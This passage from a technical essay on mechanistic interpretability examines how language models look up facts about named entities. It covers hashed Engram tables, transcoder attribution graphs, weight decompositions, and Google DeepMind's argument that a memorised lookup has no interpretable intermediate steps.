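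"Michael Duncan" and "Michael Jordan" share a token but no rows. Raising the score of one name therefore needn't affect the other, which removes the swapped-name problem.

Each table in Engram's main experiment has about 2.3 million rows. The simplified vocabulary allows almost 10 billion token pairs, or over 4,000 per row, although most of these pairs never occur in text. Two particular pairs will almost never share all eight of their rows, but many sequences still share each row. Adding more hash functions helps only modestly, according to *Tensorizing Engram* (2026).

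Collisions may do less harm than expected. Lin (2026), in *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory*, gave each of the 100,000 most frequent two-token sequences its own row, did the same for three-token sequences, and kept the total number of parameters fixed. The two-token sequences account for about 55% of lookups and the three-token sequences for about 23%. The loss was 4.480, compared with 4.481 for ordinary hashing, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. However, the network was small and trained on only 82 million tokens, and rare names, for which a table seems most useful, still shared rows.

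Engram also handles only short names. Cheng and colleagues motivate it with the example "Diana, Princess of Wales", which took Vicuna about six layers to resolve. But the longest sequence in their main experiment is three tokens, so at "Wales" the module can look up only "Princess of Wales", and the rest of the network still has to combine that with "Diana".

### Equal parameters and equal computation

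A table could help simply by adding parameters, so Cheng and colleagues kept the total fixed. Their baseline was a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces most MLPs with many smaller ones (experts) and runs only a few of them on each token. To make room for 5.7 billion parameters of Engram tables at layers 2 and 15 of 30, they cut the number of experts to choose from in each layer from 72 to 55. Both models have 26.7 billion parameters, use 3.8 billion of them per token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

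| Test | Baseline | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about lesser-known entities) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 55.7 | 59.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 |

Surprisingly, the gains in this table are smallest on the two tests of plain factual recall. We would expect this if Engram mainly freed layers for other computation. The small gains also suggest that the baseline's extra experts stored facts almost as well as the Engram tables did.

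A table can replace only part of a network. In smaller models, the loss was lowest when 20% to 25% of the parameters not used for a given token were allocated to Engram instead of experts. At about 60%, the model no longer beat the baseline.

Table parameters also improve a model much less than parameters used on every token. Kocur trained models on Polish texts from before 1918, adding tables with about as many parameters as the network itself. Each added parameter replaced only 0.14 to 0.31 ordinary ones. A network of 47 million parameters with about a billion more in its tables did worse than a plain network of 107 million. This is consistent with the Engram result, since Engram's tables replaced experts that were inactive most of the time.

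### Do early layers resemble later ones?

Cheng and colleagues examined what the table changes inside the network by converting each layer's vector into next-token probabilities and comparing these with the model's final probabilities. In the early layers, the Engram model's probabilities were closer to its final ones than the baseline's were.

They then used centered kernel alignment to compare the two models' vectors at the last tokens of names. This method measures how similar the vectors for each pair of names are within a layer, then checks how closely these similarities match those in a layer of the other model. It works even if the two models use different directions for the same information. Layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the baseline, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the table effectively makes the network deeper.

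That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the method compares which names have similar vectors, not what the vectors contain. A table that added a different meaningless code to each name would also separate the names early, and this alone could make layer 5 look like a later layer. Probing for attributes would be more informative. If a probe could recover an athlete's sport several layers earlier than in the baseline, the table would be supplying more than a code. Zeroing the early MLPs at names would directly test whether the table relieves them of work. If it does, zeroing them should do less damage in the Engram model than in the baseline.

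A test of the table's placement fits better with the idea that the table relieves early layers of work. In a 12-layer model with a single Engram module, loss was lowest with the module at layer 2 and rose as the module moved deeper. Layer 1 was worse than layer 2, probably because the gate needs context from at least one round of attention.

### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues set Engram's output to zero in the trained model. The model kept 29% to 44% of its original performance on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the passage contains the needed information. General damage to the model therefore does not fully explain the drop in factual recall.

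Large released models also depend on such tables. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion Engram parameters, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes one with 51 billion parameters in a similar table. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, set every row in both models to zero:

| Model | PopQA before | PopQA after | TriviaQA before | TriviaQA after |
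|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.4 | 15.6 | 82.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 39.6 | 26.7 | 75.4 | 65.7 |

DeepSeek's model still gave well-formed answers, but with the wrong facts. Its score fell far more on PopQA, which asks about lesser-known entities, so the rest of the network apparently stores many of the better-known facts.

These losses don't measure how many facts a model gains from having a table. On Kocur's quiz of historical facts, the largest model with tables answered 24.0% of the questions correctly, but only 6.7% when the tables for token sequences were zeroed. A network of the same size trained without tables scored 23.3%. The model with tables seems to have learned to rely on them for facts that an ordinary network would have stored elsewhere.

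Cheng and colleagues call Engram the primary repository of the model's factual knowledge, which is also somewhat overstated. A row might only identify Michael Jordan, while later experts supply his sport, and recall would still collapse without the table. The entity cells in Qwen2.5 may similarly give access to facts stored elsewhere. *User as Engram* (2026) reports an experiment that makes this explanation more plausible for early layers. Rows written to produce a particular answer worked every time when a late layer read them, but only 25% to 31% of the time when an early layer did. Those rows were deliberately edited, though, and ordinary training may use early rows differently.

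### A table that training ignored

In some models, the table contributes almost nothing. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) trained two models with hashed tables of two- and three-token sequences, and their gates nearly closed, with an average of at most 0.0031 everywhere after pretraining. Deleting the larger model's 1.77-billion-parameter table changed the loss by less than 0.001.

Vollmer suspects that short convolutions in the first two layers had already combined neighboring tokens, and that collisions made the table too noisy to be useful. Neither explanation is fully convincing. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has short convolutions in its early layers, but its table clearly matters. The tables in Cheng and colleagues' main experiment had only about 30% more rows each than Vollmer's.

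The design of the gate may be a better explanation. Engram compares the residual stream with the fetched vector, so its gate can close for a misleading row and open for a useful one. Vollmer's gate depends only on the residual stream and a fixed learned vector, so it can't detect a bad row. If the rows are often misleading, training can avoid the noise only by closing the gate for good and bad rows alike. (A configuration error also meant that attention trained with a different optimizer than Vollmer intended, which may have played a part.)

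### Replacing a computation doesn't identify it

Despite this exception, Engram is good evidence that a fixed table can take over much of the work of recognizing short token sequences. Its rows depend only on two or three tokens, so that part of the work requires neither the surrounding text nor several layers of computation.

But the comparisons above don't show that ordinary MLPs compute a hash. They could all have the same results if the baseline used single-step detokenization, because a table could do that work too.

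Engram is closer to strict hash and lookup than anything researchers have found in an ordinary model. Its hash functions are fixed before training, so they work the same way on known and unknown names, and only the table rows and later weights can contain facts. Pythia's early MLPs, by contrast, responded differently to the names of real athletes, so how they combine tokens depends on what the model has learned.

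### Reading the table

With an explicit table, researchers can calculate exactly which rows a name uses and which other sequences share them. They have no equivalent list of the sequences that activate an MLP neuron, so they can rarely rule out that the neuron also responds to unrelated text.

The gates are also easy to interpret. For the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", Chen and colleagues found that one of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's gates was 0.035 at "The" but between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". Over 4,000 questions, gates tended to be smaller for frequent sequences. Cheng and colleagues published similar visualizations for names such as "Alexander the Great", but their model has eight gates per token, and they chose the ones that best matched meaningful patterns.

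Researchers can also move or edit a table. In *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026), a model learned to use another model's frozen table. *User as Engram* describes writing individual facts into rows. Recall was 99.2% when a question asked for one fact directly. When a question required combining two facts, the model succeeded 91% of the time if the question's last few tokens overlapped with those that triggered the second fact, but 13% of the time if it had to infer the connection.

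A row's meaning is much harder to determine, because it depends on the value matrix, the other rows fetched with it and every later layer. This is true even of a row written to hold one known answer. In *User as Engram*, some of these rows had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the answer's token after the value matrix, but rows optimized for better recall had a similarity of only 0.16 to 0.24.

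## Tracing name lookup with learned features

Ordinary MLPs have no readable lookup table, but researchers can train a second network to express an MLP's computation in terms of features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. Ideally, a feature responds to only one thing, such as a particular person or discussions of basketball, while many neurons respond to several unrelated things. If a model looks up names in meaningful steps, this method should be a good way to find those steps.

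### Describing a state or replacing a computation

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x from inside the model and learns to rebuild the same vector from a few directions in a very long list:

x ≈ a₁(x)d₁ + a₂(x)d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and aᵢ(x) is its activation. On any given token, nearly all features have zero activation. An autoencoder applied to the vector at "Jordan" after the early MLPs might find one direction for Michael Jordan and another for basketball. These features describe the model's state at that point, but not the computation that produced it.

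A transcoder uses the same kind of sum to predict an MLP's output from its input:

MLP(x) ≈ a₁(x)d₁ + a₂(x)d₂ + …

Researchers can therefore replace the MLP with the transcoder and calculate how much each earlier feature contributes to a later one. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested this on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

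Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder to study models at Anthropic. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of which were active on a typical token. With this transcoder in place of every MLP, the model's top next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. (The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.)

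To match the original model exactly on a particular prompt, the researchers add an error term at each MLP to correct what the transcoder got wrong. They also fix the attention weights and the normalization at their values from the original run. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and error terms. These contributions are the edges of what Anthropic calls an attribution graph. Error terms have no incoming edges, because the researchers copy them from the original model without explaining where they came from.

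### The graph for Michael Jordan

The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" (65% probability). Ameisen and colleagues grouped related features by hand and found two main paths to this answer.

One path starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and runs through features for sports in general and for naming a sport. These features raise the scores of basketball, football and other sports. The other path starts at the name and runs through features for discussions of basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Some features at the name also have edges that reach the answer directly, through attention alone.

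The features at "Jordan" are messier than this outline suggests. They include features that respond to "Michael", a layer 1 feature that responds to the pair "Michael Jordan", and features for other celebrities. Others respond both to Jordan and to unrelated things, and one of these is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. Several of the features are partial detectors that also respond to other people, which is roughly what single-step detokenization predicts. However, under that hypothesis the detectors would be neurons, whereas these are features of a separately trained network.

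The researchers then suppressed whole groups of features in the original model. Suppressing either the name group or the sport group greatly lowered the score of "basketball" but affected the other group much less, as expected if the two paths run in parallel. Suppressing the basketball features also strongly affected the answer.

These interventions are good evidence that information about Jordan reaches the answer partly through basketball features. However, with attention fixed, suppressing a feature is almost certain to change the next feature as the graph predicts, because the edge between them measures this linear effect. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the real test is whether later effects, such as the change in the final answer, also match the graph's predictions.

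The interventions show much less about how the model combines "Michael" with "Jordan". The name group contains both the features for "Michael" and the feature for the full name, so suppressing the group changes the inputs to the combination and its result at the same time.

### An AND gate in the replacement

The graph does show how the tokens combine. This model has no MLP in layer 0, so a layer 1 feature's input comes only from the token embeddings and what attention has copied between positions. With attention and normalization fixed, this input is a sum with one term per token, and the feature is active only if the sum exceeds a threshold. The "Michael Jordan" feature is therefore an AND gate like ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1). Its input includes no error term, because there is no earlier MLP for the transcoder to approximate.

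The swapped-name problem also applies to transcoder features. Ameisen and colleagues call it the parallelogram constraint and use it to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, adds numbers. A feature that reads the digits directly can't respond to all sums of 5 and only those, since one that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The transcoder instead has features for narrower combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and these activate the features for the sum. A "Michael Jordan" feature can activate features for basketball in the same way.

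But a transcoder could contain this feature regardless of how the MLP works. Suppose the MLP is a random hash in which "Michael Jordan" activates 100 randomly chosen neurons out of 400. A transcoder can reproduce the output for this name with a single feature that detects the two tokens and writes the sum of those 100 neurons' output vectors. The graph would then contain a "Michael Jordan" feature even though no neuron in the model is specific to him.

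Training favors this kind of shortcut because it rewards a transcoder for using few features, and a famous name appears often enough to justify its own feature. In a toy model described on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research site, a transcoder trained on data with repeated examples departed from the true mechanism, even though it only had to replace one nonlinear step.

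So the graph shows how the transcoder combines the two names, but for the original model it shows only that something specific to the pair appears in the first MLP's output. This timing fits the finding that even MLP 1 in Pythia responds more strongly to the names of real athletes, and suggests that models start combining names as soon as an MLP receives both tokens.

### When two steps look like one

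Cross-layer transcoders can also hide the intermediate stages of a computation, which matters for hash and lookup. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a toy model with a known mechanism and found that these transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step ones that gives the right outputs.

Here is how this could happen with a name. Suppose layer 1 writes a code c for Michael Jordan, and layer 5 reads c and writes b, the direction for basketball. An accurate replacement would need two features:

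| Replacement | Feature in layer 1 | Feature in layer 5 | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Detects the name and writes c | Detects c and writes b | 2 |
| Shortcut | Detects the name, writes c to layer 1's output and b to layer 5's | None | 1 |

Both versions reproduce the two MLP outputs perfectly, but training favors the shortcut because it uses fewer active features. The graph would then go directly from the name to basketball and look like single-step detokenization, even though the model used hash and lookup.

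A transcoder that writes only to its own layer's output can't take this shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two types on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The graph from the single-layer transcoders had a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, all of which the cross-layer version merged into layer 1 features. The merged graph is much easier to read, but it hides amplification, which made several of the Pythia results hard to interpret.

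Single-layer transcoders leave more unexplained than cross-layer ones. In the graphs for a prompt about interviews with patent examiners, 61% of the influence on the answer traced back through features to the prompt's tokens with cross-layer transcoders, compared with 37% with single-layer ones. The rest started from error terms. Single-layer transcoders would still be a sensible choice when looking for a two-step lookup, despite their larger errors.

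### Rare names and the error terms

Michael Jordan is about the easiest case for these tools because the name is so common. The transcoder for the 18-layer model was trained on roughly 3 billion tokens. A name that occurs once in 10 million tokens would appear about 300 times in that sample, but a name that occurs once in a billion would appear only about three times, which is probably too few for the transcoder to learn a separate feature for it. The model may still know something about the person with the rarer name, since a model usually trains on far more text than its transcoder does.

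Models recall rare facts to varying degrees. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well 16 models recall scholarly references. Recall followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the model's size and the topic's frequency in its training data. Recall improved gradually over a wide middle range, which extended to rarer topics in larger models. Names in this range would be the most useful for testing transcoders, because the model recalls facts about them but the transcoder is unlikely to have a feature for each one.

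A transcoder's error terms for invented names could also help distinguish the two hypotheses. If an MLP hashes all names, its output for an invented pair includes a part specific to that pair. A transcoder with no feature for the pair can reproduce only the contributions of the separate tokens, so that part ends up in the error term. Google DeepMind's measure of broken additive structure should then be close to 1 for these error terms, since swapping the names' surnames would give unrelated errors. If early MLPs recognize only known names, the errors for invented names should be smaller and more additive. Transcoders also make larger errors on unusual text, so the comparison would need a control such as rare single-token names.

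### Features for known and unknown entities

A feature can have a clear meaning even if the computation that produces it is unclear. For example, *Do I Know This Entity?* used sparse autoencoders to find directions for known and unknown entities. Steering along these directions could make the model refuse to answer questions about known entities, or make up facts about unknown entities when it would otherwise have refused.

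The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the directions they found also controlled refusals in the chat version. Chat training seems to have used a signal that already existed. The directions also disrupted the attention heads that carry an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt. Anthropic's attribution graphs leave out these effects because they keep attention fixed.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for known entities suppress features for being unable to answer. The graph of a single prompt includes only active features, so it omits the suppressed ones. The researchers found those by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin", a name the model doesn't know.

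Because of the swapped-name problem, a direction for "known" can't come directly from the sum of the tokens, so a nonlinear step must come first. The autoencoder finds the result of this step but not the step itself. In principle, a model could also recognize a name without identifying the person. It could use neurons like the canceling pairs in the toy network for athletes' names to decide whether to answer, and look up the facts separately.

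### Sorting weights by curvature

Other methods take apart the model's weights instead of its activations. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes one that separates memorized content from more general abilities.

Curvature measures how quickly the model's loss rises when its weights move in a given direction. Suppose each of 1,000 names depends on its own direction in the weights, with a curvature of 100 for that name and 0 for all the others. The average curvature of each of these directions over all the names is 0.1. A shared direction with a curvature of 1 for every name has an average of 1. Each specialized direction is therefore ten times flatter than the shared one on average, even though its curvature is 100 times higher for the name that depends on it.

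Goodfire estimates the average curvature of the weights in each MLP matrix, splits the matrix into components ranging from steep to flat, and removes the flattest ones. This greatly reduces the model's ability to recite memorized text. It also harms recall of facts and, more surprisingly, arithmetic, while logical reasoning and questions about a supplied passage suffer much less. Removing the lookup tables from Engram models similarly hurt performance on factual tests more than on reading comprehension.

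The result suggests that facts about individual entities depend on weights that few other inputs use. Both hypotheses are compatible with this, because the facts have to be stored somewhere under either one. They make different predictions about the step that combines the tokens. If that step is a general-purpose hash, it serves all names, so its weights should be relatively steep and survive the edit. If it uses neurons tuned to particular people, the edit should remove most of those neurons.

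Researchers could check this in Pythia by removing the flattest components from the early MLPs and repeating two of Google DeepMind's measurements. If the outputs for names were still non-additive but a newly trained probe could no longer predict the sport, the model would seem to have kept a hash but lost the lookup. If both effects disappeared, the weights that combine the tokens would probably be specific to particular names.

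### Breaking the weights into components

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, take a different approach, also at Goodfire. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component reads one direction v from its input and writes one direction u. Training optimizes the components so that only a few matter on any given token, and removing the rest, fully or partly and in any combination, doesn't change the model's output much. An adversary searches for the combinations that change the output most.

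This condition addresses the problem with the "Michael Jordan" feature. A decomposition could have a separate component for every training example, with only the right one switched on each time. It would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly but reveal nothing about how the model works. The adversary can also switch on components meant for other examples, and these would ruin the output unless they were irrelevant.

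When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available components eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of features in their transcoders, however, grew roughly in proportion to the space available. Whether a person gets a feature may therefore depend partly on the size of the transcoder.

So far, the method has worked on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. It describes the model with about 10,000 components, of which around 205 are active per token. With only the active components switched on, the model performs about as well as it did after 12% of its training. A longer adversarial search still finds combinations of supposedly unimportant components that drastically change the output. The case studies cover pronouns and closing brackets, not facts about people.

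Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, studied facts about people using an earlier version of the method. They decomposed the smallest GPT-2 using just two sentences, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. In the first MLP, they found one component that was active only on "obe" (the end of "Kobe"), one only on "Bryant" and one only on "Woods". Suppressing an athlete's components in the original model made the correct sport much less likely, with little effect on the other athlete. For Bryant, suppressing both the "obe" and "Bryant" components worked best.

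The component at "obe" can't depend on "Bryant", because that token comes later. Christensen and Smith suggest that "Kobe" alone is strongly associated with basketball. This seems right, but then the model may be adding up two separate clues instead of recognizing a pair. With only two sentences, the decomposition also didn't have to distinguish Kobe Bryant from other people called Bryant. Athletes with common first names and surnames would be a much better test.

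Scaling up is another difficulty. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one weight matrix in each of three larger models. They then showed a language model five examples, four of which activated the same component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 20%. Goodfire's method scored 20% on Gemma 2 2B and 22% on Qwen3 8B. Cao and colleagues' method, which ties each component to a feature of the model's activations, scored 62% and 57%.

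Cao and colleagues also applied their method to every layer of the smallest GPT-2. In the layer 7 MLP, a component that reads mentions of NBC, ABC and Fox interacts strongly with one that writes a more general direction for news. This looks like an interpretable attribute lookup, although it starts from a group of similar companies rather than one name. The components for people's names were less specific. For example, the researchers had hoped to find one that responds to the token after "John", but found one that responds to any token after a name.

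None of these components can recognize a pair of names by itself. Each one multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, so the swapped-name identity applies to its output. In Cao and colleagues' method, a separately trained network also determines when each component is active, and this network could be combining the names instead of the model's weights. In the model itself, the AND has to come from the neurons between an MLP's two weight matrices, where the contributions of several components add up and pass through the nonlinear function. Bushnaq and colleagues have only preliminary results on how components interact there.

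## Can a memorised table be broken into meaningful steps?

Transcoders and weight decompositions can explain a lookup only if there are meaningful steps between the name and the facts. After six or seven person-months on Pythia, a Google DeepMind team could not explain how the five MLPs find an athlete's sport, and came to suspect that no such steps exist. The team argues that a network that memorises facts acts as a lookup table, and that a lookup table has no internal structure to explain.

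### The argument

A task is pure memorisation if the answers you already know don't help with new cases, except by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help you guess Donovan Mitchell's team.

A microfeature is a property of one example or a few closely related ones, such as "is Michael Jordan". A macrofeature is a property of many examples, such as "first name is George", and it may or may not help predict the answer.

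Google DeepMind illustrates the difference with colored points on a plane. If the colors form a checkerboard of nine clusters, a network can work out which cluster a point belongs to and give that cluster's color. "Is in cluster 4" is then a useful macrofeature, and it works for new points too. If someone has colored the points at random, only a point's identity determines its color. (Many points share the property "is blue", but that is the answer itself, so the network can't use it to find the answer.)

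Applied to athletes, the argument has four premises:

1. Recalling an athlete's sport from their name is close to pure memorisation.
2. In pure memorisation, no macrofeature that is available before the lookup helps predict the answer.
3. Any intermediate state that helps produce the answer must therefore be a mixture of microfeatures, and the network has no need to choose mixtures that correspond to a macrofeature.
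4. To explain a network as a circuit, we need intermediate states that we can understand as features.

It follows that nobody can explain the lookup as a circuit, except trivially, by writing out the whole table. The second premise is true by definition, because a task with a helpful macrofeature wouldn't be pure memorisation. The other three are open to question.

### Every neuron is a table

We can always describe a network in terms of microfeatures by running it on every name and writing down what each neuron outputs. Suppose a network has two neurons and stores the sports of three athletes. It returns "basketball" if neuron A's output is larger than neuron B's, and "baseball" if it is smaller.

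| Athlete | Neuron A | Neuron B | A − B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | 3 | 1 | 2 | Basketball |
| Aaron Judge | 1 | 4 | −3 | Baseball |
| Tim Duncan | 2 | 0 | 2 | Basketball |

Each column is a combination of microfeatures:

A = 3 × is_LeBron_James + 1 × is_Aaron_Judge + 2 × is_Tim_Duncan

B = 1 × is_LeBron_James + 4 × is_Aaron_Judge + 0 × is_Tim_Duncan

A − B = 2 × is_LeBron_James − 3 × is_Aaron_Judge + 2 × is_Tim_Duncan

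So each neuron is a table over all the names, and the network adds up the tables. Training has to find tables whose weighted sum favors the right sport for every athlete.

This description is exact, because a neuron has one output for each name and the list of names is finite. But it explains very little. It doesn't show how the weights produce a 3 for LeBron James, and we would have to run the network again to add a fourth athlete. For Pythia's five MLPs and 1,500 athletes, the tables would contain about 75 million numbers, although the facts contain at most about 2,400 bits.

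An untrained network can be described just as exactly as a sum of tables, though the sum doesn't give the right sports. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They want researchers to test every explanation against explicit alternatives. The sum of tables would fail any such test because it fits every possible network.

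Networks that generalise have these tables too. Google DeepMind's example is a neuron in an image model that detects a vertical edge on the left of the picture. A table could list the neuron's output for every image in a dataset, but "detects a vertical edge on the left" is much shorter and also predicts its output on new images. The claim about pure memorisation is that no such shorter description exists.

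### How much of recall is memorisation?

Most real tasks allow some rules of thumb. To form the plural of an English noun, you can usually add "s", but you have to memorise exceptions such as "children". Google DeepMind calls such tasks memorisation with rules of thumb. It expects to find meaningful features for the rules but not for the exceptions.

Athletes' names also contain hints. A probe on the separate tokens was right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and 86% for the five-MLP model. The tokens alone therefore account for roughly a third of the model's accuracy above chance.

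This third of the task may still involve memorisation. If only one famous athlete has a certain surname, the surname's embedding may already contain his sport, because Pythia learned the embedding from text about him. Even if the probe wasn't trained on him, it would then be using a fact memorised in the embedding table instead of the MLPs. A connection between a name's cultural origin and the sports popular in that culture would be a real rule, since it would also help with athletes who weren't in Pythia's training data. Researchers could measure such rules by testing the probe on athletes who became known only after that data was collected.

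Google DeepMind thinks that rules about names would be far less accurate than Pythia. That seems right, so the first premise is a good approximation for a single fact per person.

The argument that a memorised table can't be broken into meaningful steps is less convincing when a model has memorised several related facts. Suppose each point on the plane is randomly colored blue or red, and 95% of the time blue points are circles and red points are crosses. Storing color and shape separately takes 2 bits per point. Storing the color and only the exceptions to the shape rule takes about 1.29 bits per point.

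Some facts about a person can be derived from others. Once a model has retrieved "Chicago Bulls" for Michael Jordan, it could derive his sport, league and city by rules that work for all his teammates. It would still have to look up the team from his name, but the team would be a meaningful intermediate step towards the sport. There is little sign of this in Pythia, where the neurons that mattered for Jordan's sport hardly overlapped with those that mattered for his league. But removing single neurons is a poor way to detect sharing, and nobody seems to have tested the idea directly.

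### One person in many sentences

"Is Michael Jordan" is true of only one example in a list of 1,500 athletes, but it is true of thousands of sentences in a model's training text and helps predict words in all of them. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who replied to Google DeepMind's write-up, therefore counts it as a macrofeature and expects a wide enough sparse autoencoder to find it.

So whether a feature is micro or macro depends on what we count as an example. This matters for the third premise, because a language model does benefit from representing a specific famous person. It can identify Jordan once and then use the result to recall every fact about him. The entity cells in Qwen2.5 may work like this.

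A defender of the argument could reply that such a model has merely split one table into two, one from names to people and one from people to facts. But the split would still be worth knowing about. For example, it would let us predict that suppressing a single internal state removes everything the model knows about Jordan, which we couldn't predict from the list of neuron outputs.

Chan gives a purer example of memorisation, the canary string. This is a unique random sequence of characters that benchmark creators often put in their files so that anyone can check whether a model has trained on them. Language models can often recite these strings, which contain nothing to generalise from. Chan doubts that a sparse autoencoder would help explain this, and worries that pure memorisation limits ambitious interpretability even in very large networks. If models use hash and lookup, which Chan treats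 as the worst case, there may be no interesting features to recover.

### Structure that the task doesn't require

Even for a random table, the third premise shows only that the network doesn't *need* meaningful intermediate states, not that it has none.

One reason to expect some structure is that the same neurons are also used for other predictions. An athlete's nationality may not help predict their sport, but a language model also has to predict nationalities. The neurons that help look up athletes' sports could therefore also group athletes by country.

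Another possibility, though a speculative one, is that models use something like mnemonics. A reader of Google DeepMind's write-up gave an example from base64, a way of encoding data as text, in which "VA==" stands for the letter "T". Somebody could remember this by noticing that "VA" and "T" spell "VAT", the abbreviation for value added tax. A model might similarly attach a new fact to an association it already has. The intermediate step would then have a meaning, but nobody studying the task would think to look for it.

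*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Goodfire researcher Cammarata, presents evidence of order in neurons more generally. Cammarata audited neurons in Qwen3 32B, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. By his preliminary estimate, roughly 90% of these sides have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He thinks many apparently unrelated responses develop through small, sensible steps. For instance, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

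In the image models Cammarata trained, smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and didn't pack unrelated things into the same neuron. If neurons in the early layers of language models work the same way, the ones that fire for Michael Jordan should mostly respond to people or things connected with him, not to an arbitrary selection of names.

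However, Cammarata notes that his figures depend on how far down the range of activations one looks. A lookup could rely on many weak activations that seem unimportant individually. Even if every neuron had a clear function, we would still need to explain how a particular set of them produces "basketball".

Google DeepMind has some evidence that memorising networks lack structure, but it never published the details. The team trained networks with one or two MLP layers to map pairs of integers to random binary labels. Although they knew every fact the networks had to store and could generate as much data as they wanted, they found no sparse structure or meaningful intermediate states, and the networks were no easier to interpret than Pythia. When Chan asked where these experiments were, the team explained privately that they had left them out because the results were uniformly negative.

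Experiments are hard to assess when their network sizes and methods haven't been published. How close the networks were to their storage capacity could matter a lot. In the 2026 challenge on memorising token pairs, the input weights of trained networks looked more orderly when there were few facts to store. Failing to find structure in networks near capacity would therefore be weak evidence about networks with room to spare.

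### Organisation without meaningful features

The fourth premise concerns only one style of explanation. A programmer can understand a hash table completely even though the slot numbers mean nothing. They can explain how the program computes a slot and what it does there, and the explanation works for any data. A network's lookup could likewise be organised in a way we can explain, even if its intermediate states don't correspond to any property of a person.

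Google DeepMind suggests that a memorising network might be organised like bagging, a standard machine learning method in which many weak classifiers train on different random samples of the data and then vote. Perhaps each neuron is a weak classifier that is only slightly better than chance and doesn't need to mean anything on its own. If each neuron is right 55% of the time on a two-way choice and their errors are independent, a majority vote of 101 neurons is right about 84% of the time, and a vote of 1,001 neurons about 99.9%.

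One way to test this hypothesis is to remove random groups of neurons and check whether accuracy falls as the voting formula predicts. Simple voting already looks doubtful for Pythia's five MLPs as a whole, since cutting the connections between them substantially hurt performance, but it might still describe the neurons within one layer.

The team sees two problems with this line of research. First, there are endless hypotheses of this type, and whenever an experiment rules one out, a similar one that is harder to test replaces it, which is roughly what happened with partial hash and lookup. Second, the answer has no clear use. For example, knowing that a lookup resembles bagging wouldn't obviously help anyone monitor or correct a model.

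### Early MLPs as a black box

The team advises studying the vectors that early MLPs produce instead of asking how the MLPs compute facts. Researchers already treat token embeddings this way. They look for meaningful directions in the embeddings, but not for a mechanism that turns the token "Jordan" into its vector, because the vector is just an entry in a table. Under the proposal, they would treat the first 10% to 20% of a model's layers as a similar table for names and other known entities.

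There are three reasons for this. Linear probes can easily read the attributes from the output. The set of known entities is far smaller than the set of all possible texts, so treating these layers as a table is more reasonable than treating the whole model as one. The team expects that most of the computation that matters for safety happens in later layers, which use the facts after they have been looked up.

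Nanda and colleagues add that little would be lost by not looking inside the early MLPs, because the text before an athlete's name hardly affects the early vectors, so retrieving facts seems to be all these MLPs can do there. This is the weakest of the reasons. In ordinary text, more distant words gain influence during the same layers that look up the sport, and Pythia's early MLPs also respond more strongly to familiar names. But such effects should show up in the output vectors, so they are more a reason to study those vectors broadly than to look inside the MLPs.

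Checking what a black box adds is harder. The team acknowledges that without knowing the mechanism, it could be hard to confirm that we have found every fact the MLPs write. Their partial answer is to measure how much of the model's performance the known facts explain. For example, if removing the early MLPs' output raises the loss on typical text by 2, and restoring only the known facts lowers it by 1.8, those facts explain 90% of the effect.

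This measure barely reflects rare facts. If a certain fact matters for only one token in 10 million, and lacking it adds 5 units of loss on that token, the average loss rises by only 0.0000005. A score of 90%, or even 99.9%, therefore gives no information about whether a model has memorised a particular secret.

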